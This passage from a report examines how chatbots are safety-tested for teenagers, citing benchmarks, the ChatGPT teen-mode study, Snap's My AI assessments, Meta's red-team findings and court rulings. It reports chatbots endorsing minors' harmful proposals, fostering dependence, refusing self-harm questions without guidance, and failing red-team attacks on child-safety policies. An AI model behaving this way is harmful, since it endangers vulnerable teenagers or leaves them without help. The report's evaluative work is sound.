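These benchmarks all tested general models. The evidence on companion products is thinner, older and worse. *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues, 2025) examined 15 companion chatbots and 10 general assistants. One investigator posed as an adolescent in three situations involving suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and substance use. Two paediatricians rated the 75 transcripts without knowing which chatbot had produced them.

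| Rating of the conversation | Companion chatbots | General assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Clinically appropriate | 22% | 83% |
| Recognised that the user needed further care | 40% | 90% |
| Referred the user to a specific resource | 11% | 73% |
| Given the top rating for empathy | 42% | 93% |

The result in the empathy row is surprising because companion chatbots are meant to provide emotional closeness. Nine of the 15 companions set their minimum age at 18. For those nine, the test shows how the chatbot would respond to a teenager who got past the age limit, or to teenagers generally if the company lowered the limit without changing anything else.

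Brewster and colleagues had only three conversations with each chatbot, so the 75 conversations are not independent. The gaps are large enough that this probably doesn't affect the overall ranking. But the data are from the first half of 2025, and the products have changed since.

A smaller study had similar findings. In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* (2025), fictional teenagers put six harmful proposals to each of ten chatbots. The two companion chatbots endorsed 58% of the proposals, compared with 25% for the eight that acted as therapists. All ten responded at once to explicit talk of suicide or violence, but three supported a depressed girl who wanted to join her AI friends "in eternity". *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a review of the clinical evidence, likewise reports that chatbots handle explicit statements markedly better than earlier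 models did but still have problems detecting risk and responding to it.

### Automated graders and imaginary children

Apart from the paediatricians' ratings, the scores are of uncertain reliability because AI models did most of the grading in the larger tests. Arif and colleagues used a single AI judge, chosen partly for its low cost, and did not calibrate its scores against those of human experts. Misra and colleagues compared three AI judges, which agreed in 85% of cases but may have made the same mistakes.

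Mock and colleagues checked their AI judge more thoroughly than the other studies did. Ten clinicians reviewed 30 conversations, and the judge matched their majority view 91% of the time. Most of those matches were about whether a criterion applied to the conversation. Only 58 cases tested the harder question of how well the chatbot had met the criterion, and agreement on those was 0.66, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. That is high enough to support the fall from 54% to 15%, but small differences between chatbots are less certain.

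A grader also needs to know who the user is. In the experiment by Kempermann and colleagues, the effect of leaving out the user's profile depended on how vulnerable the user was. For people with few vulnerabilities, the scores without a profile were about right or slightly too harsh. For moderately vulnerable people, they were about a point too generous on health questions and roughly right on money. For highly vulnerable people, they were two points too generous in both areas. An average over all users could look accurate and hide the error for the people at most risk. The profiles described adults, so the study supports telling graders about the user but gives no correction that a company could apply to minors.

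The young users in these tests were also simulated, with AI models playing them. Four clinicians judged the model in Mock and colleagues' test "very realistic" as a teenager in seven of twelve ratings and "mostly realistic" in the rest, but no adolescents checked its messages. For KIDBench, annotators judged 70% of a sample of the simulated child's questions clearly childlike and 4% not childlike at all. Arif and colleagues had altered the model that played the child so that it would not refuse the role in sensitive scenes.

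The tests also do not reproduce the mix of conversations that real minors have. KIDBench has the same number of questions in each category, and the cases in the other tests were also chosen for the risks they contain. Their failure rates, such as the 52% for indirect suicide risk, are therefore weak evidence of how often a teenager will encounter such a failure.

The largest gap is that these studies all grade what a chatbot wrote, and none followed real children to find out whether they rang the hotline, told a parent or felt worse a month later. Some earlier tests for young users measured whether a model refused unsafe requests. Mock and colleagues point out that a refusal score does not show whether the model detects risks that emerge over time or gives support suited to the user's age. A refusal can also fail the child, as in KIDBench, where 84% of the replies about self-harm refused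 without giving adequate guidance.

### ChatGPT before and after its teen mode

The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) is the closest thing so far to a before-and-after trial on a product that teenagers use. Testers ran a set of prompts between 13 July and 17 August 2026, then ran the same set again between 25 August and 28 September, after the teen mode launched. They ran more than 4,000 prompts in total, about half in each round, nearly all on accounts registered to users aged 13 to 17.

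Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource. Testers then recorded what ChatGPT offered in reply to those 201.

| What the reply contained | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referral to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
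| At least one of these three | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to speak to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

The Youth AI Safety Institute's lead finding was that ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted referrals after the launch (the remaining 26% in the fourth row). It had missed 23% before, a difference of about six prompts, so little of the miss rate can be attributed to the teen mode. The drop in hotline referrals was larger, at about twenty prompts. Each kind of referral became less common by nine or ten points, while the share of replies with any referral barely changed, which means that many replies went from offering several kinds of help to offering fewer. ChatGPT's messages also became about half as long.

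The results differed sharply by topic, which the averages do not show. The share of replies with a hotline fell from 63% to 3% on depression and from 88% to 77% on suicide and self-harm, but rose from 4% to 58% on substance use. Common Sense Media and a Stanford laboratory had already found in November 2025 that ChatGPT and three other chatbots handled explicit talk of suicide better than before but still missed other conditions (Common Sense Media, 2025). The depression result suggests that this problem persisted.

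The Youth AI Safety Institute's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* justifies the 95% pass mark for detecting a clear crisis on the grounds that a miss can result in a death, though it accepts that no product will be perfect. ChatGPT fell short on suicide and self-harm, psychosis and mania, and disordered eating. It had also missed the crisis-referral mark before the launch. In both rounds, 88% of replies on suicide and self-harm offered some resource. Advice to talk to a trusted adult became more common, but it does not count as a resource. Readers who think a parent is often the right first contact for a 13-year-old will find the shortfall less serious than the Institute does.

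In both rounds, ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play and generally gave no instructions for self-harm or extreme dieting. Clinicians considered much of its advice after the launch sound. In other respects it got worse. Nearly every reply to a crisis prompt before the launch included a question, often a check on the teenager's immediate safety, but only 13% did afterwards. The shorter messages were also harder to read, rising from roughly an eighth-grade to a tenth-grade level on the matched prompts.

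The teen mode made little difference to how much ChatGPT sounded like a friend, although OpenAI had said the mode would restrain this. The testers put 168 prompts about friendship and development to a 13-year-old's account and a 17-year-old's, and most answers were practically the same before and after teen mode. In both rounds, ChatGPT told a teenager whose friends complained about the time spent chatting, "You don't have to stop talking to me." The testers also found no meaningful difference between the answers given to the two ages.

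The Institute and OpenAI disagree most about parental alerts. Testers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's account, and had fictional teenagers talk openly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for five minutes to an hour. None of these conversations triggered an alert. The main round of tests produced four alerts, on accounts where such conversations had gone on for weeks. The Institute concluded that alerts depend more on an account's history than on the severity of what a teenager writes.

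OpenAI rejects that reading, saying in Fried's *Not safe for kids* (2026) that much of the alert testing took place before the accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours. The Institute answers that some of its accounts had been linked for longer than the three hours OpenAI had specified. Fowler's *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (2026), written for the Institute, adds that alerts still failed well after that window. The accounts that produced alerts also differed from the new ones in ways other than their history. They had been in use for weeks, and the new accounts were all on the free tier. The Institute's explanation is plausible but rests on four alerts. If either side is right, a parent who links to a teenager's account in the afternoon may get no warning that evening.

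OpenAI also told Fried that its own larger-scale data show that users under 18 were shown more hotline resources during the period. Both findings could be true, because the Institute kept the prompts fixed, whereas OpenAI's data reflect whatever teenagers wrote. For instance, hotlines could have appeared more often because more teenagers mentioned drugs, even as replies about depression got worse.

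The Institute and OpenAI disagree partly about what a safeguard is for. Parents can set Study Hours, when ChatGPT is supposed to tutor instead of supplying answers, but a teenager can leave the mode by deleting a prefix from the message. The Institute counts this as a failure. OpenAI says that, after consulting teenagers and education experts, it designed the feature to be flexible.

The Institute acknowledges that the underlying model may have changed between the two rounds, and OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra is dated during the second. The Institute also did not measure how much its testers agreed with one another. Philanthropy and industry fund it, including the makers of some products it evaluates. It says it keeps full editorial control, and it let OpenAI check a draft for factual errors but not alter the findings. Readers can use the published counts and prompt examples to question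 particular conclusions, as with the one-in-four figure, without dismissing the whole assessment.

Another test looked at minors who claim to be adults. Testers sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days from several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. They mentioned puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, and eventually said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies, but the accounts never switched to the teen mode during the test. OpenAI says that its age prediction deliberately waits for several signals and can take up to two weeks, with some added protections in the meantime, so the accounts might have switched later. But for at least that week, a 13-year-old in the same position would have used ChatGPT without the full teen safeguards, and test results from the teen mode would not have applied.

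## How an old assessment is carried forward: Snap's My AI

Companies seldom publish the internal assessments they use to approve a chatbot for release, so outsiders can rarely check whether anyone rewrote them when the users changed. A detailed record exists for My AI, the chatbot in Snap's messaging app Snapchat, because the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), demanded and obtained Snap's risk assessments in 2023. The ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024) covers five versions from nine months of that year, during which Snap opened My AI first to paying subscribers and then to everyone on Snapchat in the UK.

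Each version is a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), the written risk assessment that UK law requires before high-risk uses of personal data. A DPIA is narrower than a safety review because it starts from what a company does with people's data. But Snap also rated the chance that My AI would give harmful or misleading replies, so its DPIA overlaps a good deal with a safety review. My AI runs on OpenAI's GPT models. Snap intended it to be an "AI best friend", and users can give it a name and a personality.

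Unlike in the running example, teenagers could use My AI from the first day, so it is a weak example of a product opened to a new age group. It is still a very good example of what happens to a written judgement as a product spreads.

### Five versions in nine months

| Date | Release and investigation | Assessment | Remaining risk recorded for ages 13–17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February 2023 | | First DPIA | High, accepted |
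| 27 February | Launch to Snapchat+ subscribers | | |
| 13 April | | Second DPIA | High, accepted |
| 19 April | Release to all UK users | | |
| 19 May | ICO formally demands every version | Third DPIA | High, accepted |
| 26 May | Snap gives the ICO the newest version | Fourth DPIA | High, accepted |
| 6 October | ICO issues provisional findings | | |
| 22 November | | Fifth DPIA | No high risk remaining |
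| 21 May 2024 | ICO's final decision | | |

Snap first considered a generative AI feature in January 2023 and released My AI to paying users less than two months later. It dated the first DPIA on a Friday and launched the following Monday. The second DPIA came six days before the release to all UK users. In between, Snap asked the ICO for a meeting and put My AI on the draft agenda, but the meeting took place the day after that release.

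During the trial, about 35.5% of the people who used My AI on an average day in the UK were aged 13 to 17. Teenagers made up about 25.5% of the subscribers active on an average day in March. If both figures describe the same group of subscribers, a teenager was roughly 1.6 times as likely as an adult to use the chatbot on a given day.

After the wider release, teenagers made up about 13% of My AI's monthly users in April, compared with 35.5% of daily users earlier. The two figures are not quite comparable because one is daily and the other monthly. The smaller share also did not necessarily make teenagers a smaller concern. Their number would still have risen if the total had grown to more than about 2.7 times its earlier size, and Snap had just extended My AI from its subscribers to its entire UK user base.

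The ICO redacted the counts from its published decision, but a footnote shows that more teenagers used My AI on an average day in September 2023 than in March. The ICO's *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (2023) gives a total of several million UK users. If teenagers were still about 13% of them, that would be hundreds of thousands.

Snap gave no user numbers in its first four DPIAs. In the fourth, written five weeks after the full release, it mentioned the staggered launch and referred readers to its data science team for current figures.

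### An error in four versions

In all four early versions, Snap wrote that the risks it had identified for users in general would be "compounded" for those aged 13 to 17. It rated the likelihood of harm to them as "probable", the severity as "significant" and the overall risk as "high". In a second table, Snap also rated the residual risk to teenagers (the risk remaining after safeguards) as "high" and marked it as "accepted".

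A company whose own DPIA shows a high remaining risk must consult the ICO before it starts processing the data, and Snap had not done so. Snap told the ICO that the high rating was a mistake. A senior executive said in a witness statement that meetings on 22 to 24 February had concluded that the risk to child users was "medium". The first DPIA recorded this wrongly, and the mistake passed into the later versions "without anyone in the team noticing". The ICO accepted this explanation, though it noted some inconsistency in what Snap had told it and observed that a process Snap called rigorous had repeated an important error four times.

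If the entry had been correct, Snap would have knowingly released a product it considered high-risk for teenagers, which would be serious but would at least have been a decision. On the explanation that the ICO accepted, the document misstated the company's judgement, and nobody caught the error in three rounds of revision. If each revision had included a fresh look at the teenage risk, with an independent 70% chance of catching the wrong word, the chance of missing it all three times would have been below 3%. It seems more likely that people revised other parts of the document and left that line alone. Readers can mistake four dated versions for four reviews of a risk that the company has judged only once.

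Snap told the ICO that its detailed risk assessments were in other internal documents, which the DPIA linked to, so the people who approved My AI may have reasoned more carefully than the tables suggest. But anyone who relied on the DPIA alone had only the one-word ratings for judging the risks.

The safeguards also changed while the assessment was in use. In the first three versions, Snap listed a notice, shown when someone first used My AI, that told them not to share confidential or sensitive information. From about May 2023, that instruction appeared only on a support page. Snap described the new arrangement in the fourth DPIA. The ICO provisionally found that Snap had given no reason for the change, despite evidence that users were sharing sensitive information. In the early versions, Snap also said its internal data policies virtually eliminated the risk that someone might track conversations,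 but it didn't explain what the policies were.

### What the fifth version added

In its provisional findings of October 2023, the ICO proposed to stop Snap from processing UK users' data for My AI until Snap produced an adequate assessment. Snap delivered the fifth DPIA about seven weeks later. It contained daily and monthly user numbers for the UK, the EU and the world, and a step-by-step account of what data went to OpenAI and to Microsoft, which supplied the advertising.

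Snap now described seven risks, explaining the likelihood and severity of each, the safeguards and their effect, and the alternatives it had rejected. One risk was that teenagers might share too much with My AI or rely on it heavily for emotional support, which could lead to isolation or loneliness. Snap separately assessed the risks to users aged 13 to 17 against each of the 15 principles in the ICO's code for children's online services. It lowered its rating from "high" to "medium" for unsuitable content, and from "high" to "low" for the risk that teenagers would not understand how My AI used their data.

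The early versions had identified a greater risk to teenagers, but the first two listed no extra measures for them. The fifth listed several:

- Snap takes the lower of a user's stated age and the age it infers, and tells OpenAI's model whether the user is under 18, so that it can answer accordingly.
- The opening notice uses language that teenagers can follow and advises them to ask an adult if they are unsure about a reply.
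- Parents can see whether their teenager is using My AI. Snap later let them switch it off.
- My AI refuses to write essays, to discourage its use as a substitute for homework.

Some of this predated November. Snap had told the ICO in July that it was already passing on whether a user's stated age was between 13 and 17. The fifth DPIA documented the existing product better and also set out planned changes, such as the revised notice, which reached iPhones on 18 December and Android phones four days later.

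In *ICO's Snap My AI decision has lessons for everyone undertaking DPIAs*, a commentary for privacy professionals, Boardman jokingly summarises the regulator's preference as "Longer is better" and describes the new risk assessments as "padding out the analysis". A longer document can indeed repeat an old judgement as easily as a short one, but written reasons help the next reviewer. A reviewer can't tell from the word "medium" alone whether a risk rating still holds for a new group of users. If the stated reason is that parents can switch the chatbot off, the reviewer can check how many have done so.

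### What the ICO decided

In October 2023, the ICO provisionally found that Snap had failed to assess the risks properly before launch and had failed to consult the regulator. The ICO warned at the time that nobody should conclude from these findings that Snap had broken the law. Snap replied in writing and then at a hearing in December.

In May 2024 the ICO decided that Snap had not infringed the duty to consult. It also decided that Snap had carried out a compliant assessment as of 22 November 2023, which left no grounds for an order to stop. It made no final finding that the first four versions of the assessment had broken the law. Boardman notes that fines and reprimands for past conduct are separate from such an order.

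The ICO checked whether Snap had assessed My AI's risks. It did not decide that My AI was safe for teenagers, and on several points it expressly declined to judge whether Snap's conclusions were right. One was Snap's view that people would, if anything, be more cautious about what they shared with My AI than with a search engine. The "medium" rating for unsuitable content is still Snap's own judgment.

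In the ICO's *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024), the official in charge called the investigation "a warning shot for industry". It was a fairly mild warning, since My AI had been in use for almost nine months before Snap wrote the assessment that the ICO found compliant, and the only formal result was a better document and some added safeguards. But Snap had repeated the wrong entry through three revisions of its own and corrected it only after the ICO intervened.

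### How ordinary working habits keep an old judgement in use

The error could last without anyone at Snap acting in bad faith. Boardman points out that mistakes, unexplained cross-references and one-word entries are hard to avoid when an organisation completes many DPIAs. Templates and libraries of standard safeguards make it easy to list a measure that has little to do with the risk. Copying the last document is usually sensible, because most of it will still be true. But each copy gets a new date, so a rating made in February and copied in May looks like a judgement made in May.

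Reviewers who start from a copy will naturally concentrate on what is new. The ICO's decision doesn't establish that Snap worked this way, though an updated description of the notice beside an uncorrected rating is what one would expect if it had. Looking only at the difference saves time, but it can miss risks that arise from two changes together. Let S and P be the original system and users, and S′ and P′ the changed ones. The total change in risk is then:

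> R(S′, P′) − R(S, P) = [R(S′, P) − R(S, P)] + [R(S, P′) − R(S, P)] + I

The first bracket is the effect of the new system on the old users, and the second is the effect of the new users on the old system. I is the additional effect, positive or negative, of combining the two changes.

Suppose the firm in the running example gives its companion chatbot a long-term memory in spring and lowers the age limit in autumn. Suppose also that harmful conversations per thousand are 2 for adults without the memory, 3 for adults with it, 4 for teenagers without it and 12 for teenagers with it (these figures are invented). The spring reviewers test the memory on adults and find an increase of 1. If the autumn reviewers then consider only the effect of adding teenagers to the original chatbot's users, they find an increase of 2. Both findings are correct, but adding them to the original rate of 2 gives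 a predicted rate of 5 for teenagers with the memory. The actual rate is 12, because the interaction, I, is 7. Finding this requires testing the chatbot with its memory on teenagers, which neither team regards as its job.

Part of the problem is that every assessment depends on assumptions about who the users are, what the safeguards do and how people behave, and these often belong to different departments. At Snap, the data science team held the user figures, and the detailed reasoning was in linked documents. If the people who keep the figures don't know that a risk rating depends on them, they have no reason to warn anyone when the figures change.

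Boardman suggests an automatic check on any DPIA that records a high remaining risk. This check would probably have caught Snap's mistake within days, but it would miss a "medium" rating that was correct when written and has since become too low, which is the more common kind of stale approval.

### Automated risk review at Meta

A change gets a fresh review only if someone decides it needs one. In 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, planned to leave more of that decision to its product teams. Until then, human reviewers had done almost all of its privacy and integrity reviews, and an update could not reach billions of users without their approval. NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (2025) reported, citing internal documents, that Meta would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments.

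Under the plan, a product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases receives an "instant decision" that lists the risks and the requirements for dealing with them. Before launch, the team itself confirms that it has met the requirements. People still review some projects, including those with new risks or where the team wants more feedback. According to NPR, human review is no longer the default, and the product team decides.

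A team can get that call wrong in good faith. If the firm in the running example used such a form, the form might include a question about whether the project introduces a new kind of risk. The product manager could honestly answer no, because the project changes one number on a sign-up page and nothing in the model or its filters. The change would then count as minor because the product manager considered only the software.

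Product teams' incentives also contribute to this. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and are not evaluated mainly on privacy. NPR also reported that Meta judges its product teams partly on how quickly they launch. Krieger said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". According to EMARKETER, The Information reported in February 2025 that privacy teams might also lose authority over decisions to delay launches.

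Meta disputes NPR's account. It told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people would still handle new and complex issues, and that it audits the automated decisions. In an interview covered by IAPP's *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*, Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, called NPR's account "unfortunate mischaracterizations" and said that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta". He said that people write the rules in advance, software applies them, and anything the rules do not cover goes to a person.

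The two sides disagree less than it sounds. Sherman confirmed the questionnaire and named youth protection among the first areas where the process would apply. The remaining dispute is largely about whether a person who wrote a rule last year has made the decision when software applies that rule today. It seems fair to say so for products that person had in mind, but it is much less convincing when the product has since gained a group of users they never considered.

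Meta has a reasonable case for some automation. It reviews an average of 1,800 products, features and data practices every month, according to its *Privacy progress update*. If people handled only a tenth of these, they would still have 180 a month, but could give each more attention. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade in public policy at Facebook, told NPR that automated systems could cut duplicated effort if people check them. Software would also be less likely than a tired reviewer to write down "high" when the meeting had agreed on "medium".

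The same system can spread an old judgement further than copying does. When a new product falls outside the existing rules, senior experts at Meta decide what to do, and Meta then turns their decisions into requirements that later products can reuse. A requirement to delete data within a fixed period will probably suit most products. One based on how adults react to a warning may not suit teenagers, and if it has become stale, every product that uses it is affected. *Does Meta Care About User Safety*, by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, argues that assessing risk requires understanding who will use a product and in what setting. A questionnaire can collect that information only if someone thought to include the question.

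In October 2025 Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its risk organisation. The Week's *Meta layoffs* (2025), which draws on New York Times reporting, describes a system in which AI reviews low-risk updates and people audit them later, while people still review high-risk or novel ones. It also mentions reports that executives were frustrated with the risk team for slowing product development. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* offers a more favourable explanation, that the company had grown chaotically and finally had processes good enough to need fewer people. Both explanations may be true. The cuts alone do not show that reviews got worse, and none of this reporting identifies a Meta product that was released on a stale assessment. But if a team wrongly classes a change as low-risk, an audit after launch can catch the mistake only once users already have the product.

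Meta has since made AI central to the process. In *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, Protti (2026), Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for product, writes that AI does a first pass in most cases and that experts check its work. The AI fills in key documents before the experts see them, and manual work is meant to be "the fallback — not the default". Protti also promises continuous monitoring, so that protections keep working as products change. This could help a great deal to prevent stale approvals, because a single review before launch can't detect anything that happens afterwards. But Meta's examples are mostly of code that breaks a requirement and of laws that change, and a feature can gain many 13-year-old users without either happening.

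## Companion chatbots opened to teenagers: Meta and Character.AI

Meta and Character.AI both let teenagers use companion chatbots. Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors in November 2025, and Meta paused teenagers' access to its AI characters two months later. Neither case fits the running example well, though they are the obvious real cases to compare with it. According to court filings, safety staff at Meta raised the risks to minors and senior people overruled them. Character.AI allowed teenagers from the start, and no public record shows what it tested beforehand.

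### Warnings before AI Studio opened

Meta opened AI Studio to the American public in July 2024. The tool lets people create a chatbot with its own name and personality and share it on Meta's apps. Teenagers were bound to come across these chatbots on Instagram unless Meta kept them out. In New Mexico, nearly one in six monthly Instagram users was aged 13 to 17 in March 2024 (195,453 teenagers and 1,030,640 adults), according to internal Meta data reported in the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026).

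Much of what outsiders know about Meta's internal discussions comes from that court case. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023 over the safety of children on its platforms, before AI Studio existed. Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025) reports that Torrez won the right at a hearing on 7 November 2025 to include Meta's chatbot records. Meta had objected that this was "entirely infeasible" four months before trial. The messages that became public in January 2026 are therefore one side's selection from records that Meta had little time to produce.

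The earliest dated objection is from January 2024, when Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that a product that created romantic under-18 characters for adults was not "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, wanted to stop adults from creating such characters because "it sexualizes minors". The Western Journal, a conservative news site, quotes both. These objections are serious, but they concern what adults might do with a character that is supposed to be a child, so they don't show that anyone neglected teenage users.

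Other messages in the filing do concern teenagers. One employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls to turn GenAI off" but had met resistance from the leaders of Meta's generative AI group, according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) reports that the documents also show that Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, approved minors' access to AI companions after safety staff had warned that the companions were capable of sexual interactions. The state further alleges that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", rejected its integrity staff's recommendations, in a passage quoted in Aaj News' *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says*.

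Meta spokesman Andy Stone accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking documents", and the published material partly supports him. Engadget reports that Zuckerberg opposed "explicit" conversations between chatbots and minors, which suggests he was not simply indifferent. Some of the evidence is also second-hand. The message about parental controls comes from an exchange between two unnamed employees, and a line about Zuckerberg's preference for "choice and non-censorship" comes from someone's summary of a February 2024 meeting.

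Even on the reading most favourable to Meta, people there discussed minors and chatbots before AI Studio opened, whereas nobody did in the running example. But the published objections are opinions, and no test of the characters with teenage users from before July 2024 has become public. Outsiders can't tell how often the staff expected the chatbots to fail, or how much failure the leadership was prepared to accept.

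### A lax standard for children

In August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document that set out what the company's chatbots were allowed to do. The rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" (also quoted in Hay, Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico*). Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved them. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, said the passages about children were erroneous and inconsistent with its policies, and removed them after Reuters asked about them.

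Meta's staff had written rules specifically about children, which they used as guidance when building and training the chatbots. These rules allowed replies that most parents would want a safety test to reject. It isn't public whether Meta's testers also graded replies by these rules. If they did, they would have recorded a romantic reply to a 14-year-old as safe, and recruiting more teenage testers would not have helped. In the worked example earlier, the danger was instead that the firm would grade replies to teenagers by the standard for adults.

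An approval that relied on such a standard would have been inadequate from the start, so calling it stale would be too kind.

### The red-team report of June 2025

The best-known figures in the case come from an internal Meta report dated 6 June 2025. Meta's red team had tried to make a chatbot break the company's content policies, and succeeded in 66.8% of attempts involving child sexual exploitation, 63.6% of those involving sex-related crimes, violent crimes and hate, and 54.8% of those involving suicide and self-harm. The figures became public in February 2026, when Damon McCoy, a computer scientist at New York University, testified about them as an expert witness for the state.

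McCoy said the test results came from a product that Meta had deployed. *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*, from his university, NYU Tandon, similarly attributes violations "up to 67% of the time" to Meta's "AI chatbots" and doesn't mention an unreleased product. Meta says that the tests revealed problems, so it never launched the product, and that red teaming is meant to find failures. Axios's headline is now *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026), which follows Meta's account.

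Meta is right that teenagers would not meet a 66.8% failure rate in ordinary use. If, to use invented numbers, one teenage conversation in 10,000 resembled the red team's attempts in that category, about one in 15,000 would end in this kind of failure. At a million conversations a day, that would mean about 67 failures a day, in a category where a single one is serious. The report doesn't show that Meta's chatbots fail children two thirds of the time, or that failures would be rare.

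The disagreement over the launch matters more. If Meta is right, the report records a safety review that worked, since the product failed its test and Meta did not release it. If McCoy is right, Meta had written evidence of severe failures in a live product more than seven months before it paused teenagers' access to its characters. Deciding between these accounts requires knowing which model and safeguards the red team attacked, what age the test accounts listed, and what Meta later released with the same components. Meta's denial would matter less if the unreleased product shared its model and filters with characters that teenagers were already using.

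The red team counted violations of Meta's own policies two months before Reuters published the company's rules on romantic conversation. If those rules were in force and the testers followed them, some romantic exchanges with a child may have counted as passes. The violation rates would then be too low, since most people would count those exchanges as violations.

Whoever is right about the launch, the report came more than ten months after AI Studio opened, so it can't be the review on which Meta based that release. No such review has become public.

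### The pause on teenagers' access

In late January 2026, days before the trial began, Meta said it would temporarily block teenagers around the world from its AI characters while it built a new version with parental controls. The block covers accounts that list a teenager's date of birth and those that Meta's age-prediction system flags, according to Particle.news' *Meta Halts Teen Access to AI Characters*. The employee in the court filing had described staff pushing for parental controls.

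Teenagers kept access to Meta AI, the company's general assistant, which has its own protections for young users. It makes sense to treat the assistant and the characters separately, because teenagers are more likely to become attached to a named character with a personality than to a homework helper. But a teenager who has lost a favourite character can take the same conversation to the assistant. The pause could therefore change what teenagers ask Meta AI about, and test results from before January would not reflect that change.

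### What the New Mexico verdicts decided

The trial had two phases, and neither settled whether Meta's chatbots were safe for teenagers. In the first, a jury found in March 2026 that Meta had committed 75,000 violations of the state's Unfair Practices Act by misrepresenting its platforms or failing to disclose their risks. The jury set the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, a total of $375 million.

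To count the violations, jurors had to estimate how many people under 18 in New Mexico had used the platforms because they did not know the risks, or would have stayed away if they had known. The estimate covered Facebook and Instagram as a whole. The jury made no separate finding on chatbots, and a juror could have arrived at 75,000 without forming any view of the red-team report. The state had also built its case largely on other evidence. PBS's *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children* describes an undercover investigation in which agents opened accounts posing as children and documented the sexual solicitations they received.

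Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard the second phase without a jury. On 6 August 2026 he ruled that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right that the whole public shares, and ordered the company to pay $567 million into a fund for young people's mental health. Four of the judgment's 201 numbered paragraphs concern chatbots. The single finding of fact about them relies on testimony from Brian Levine, an expert on online child exploitation, that adults and adolescents can misuse Meta's chatbots to create sexualised interactions. Biedscheid cites McCoy on endless scrolling and notifications but never mentions the red-team report, so the judgment does not resolve the dispute over it.

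Biedscheid wrote that Meta expressed "exasperated surprise" that people were not using the chatbots as instructed, even though it had argued at length that teenagers work hard to get round its age checks. He found such misuse "not only foreseeable but reasonably expected". The running example left open whether a review is inadequate from the start if the firm should have expected people to ignore its rules. On Biedscheid's reasoning, a company that has watched teenagers evade its safeguards for years can't plausibly test a chatbot as if they will follow instructions.

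He ordered Meta to "prohibit and prevent" romantic or sexualised interactions between its chatbots and New Mexico users under 18. Meta must also stop adults in the state from using a chatbot to simulate or discuss such an interaction with a minor, which covers much of what Sinha and Davis had objected to.

The order does not require a new safety evaluation, and it sets no test or failure rate for chatbots. Taken literally, its requirement to "prevent" such conversations means that none may ever occur, which no amount of testing can establish. Elsewhere in the judgment, Biedscheid did require measurement. Meta must test changes to its system for reporting child abuse material and raise its detection rate for new material by at least 5% over five years. Meta must also report on its compliance twice a year, but Biedscheid refused the state's request for an independent monitor because the state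 had not clearly defined what the monitor would measure.

The order also has a narrow reach:

- It protects only users in New Mexico. Meta had no deadline for introducing the measures and said it would appeal, as Huamani and Schuettler (2026), in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*, reported two days after the ruling.
- Biedscheid limited his orders to Facebook and Instagram and excluded WhatsApp, where people can also talk to Meta AI. The chatbot paragraph does not name any platform, so lawyers may argue over whether it applies there.
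- The protection depends on Meta knowing who is under 18. Biedscheid considered age verification the key to safety for adolescents, but concluded that federal privacy law and the limits of his jurisdiction prevented him from ordering most of what the state wanted.

The state gives chatbots little prominence. None of the ten reforms listed in *State of New Mexico v. Meta*, a briefing on the case by the New Mexico Department of Justice, mentions them. It would be a mistake to attribute the $942 million total to Meta's chatbot failures.

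### Character.AI from launch to separate model

Character.AI opened to the public in September 2022, letting people create characters and chat with them for as long as they liked. Its terms admitted users from age 13, or from 16 in the European Union. According to the complaint in the first prominent lawsuit against the company, Apple's app store rated the app 12+ until around July 2024 and 17+ after that. For some months after the change, the company's terms still admitted 13-year-olds. Apple bases its ratings on developers' answers to a questionnaire about content, so neither rating shows that anyone had tested the chatbots with users of that age.

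| Period | What minors could do | Model they used |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 to late 2024 | Open-ended chat from 13 (16 in the EU) | Same as adults |
| December 2024 to November 2025 | Open-ended chat | Separate model for under-18s |
| From 25 November 2025 | Other features, such as stories, but no open-ended chat | No open-ended chat |

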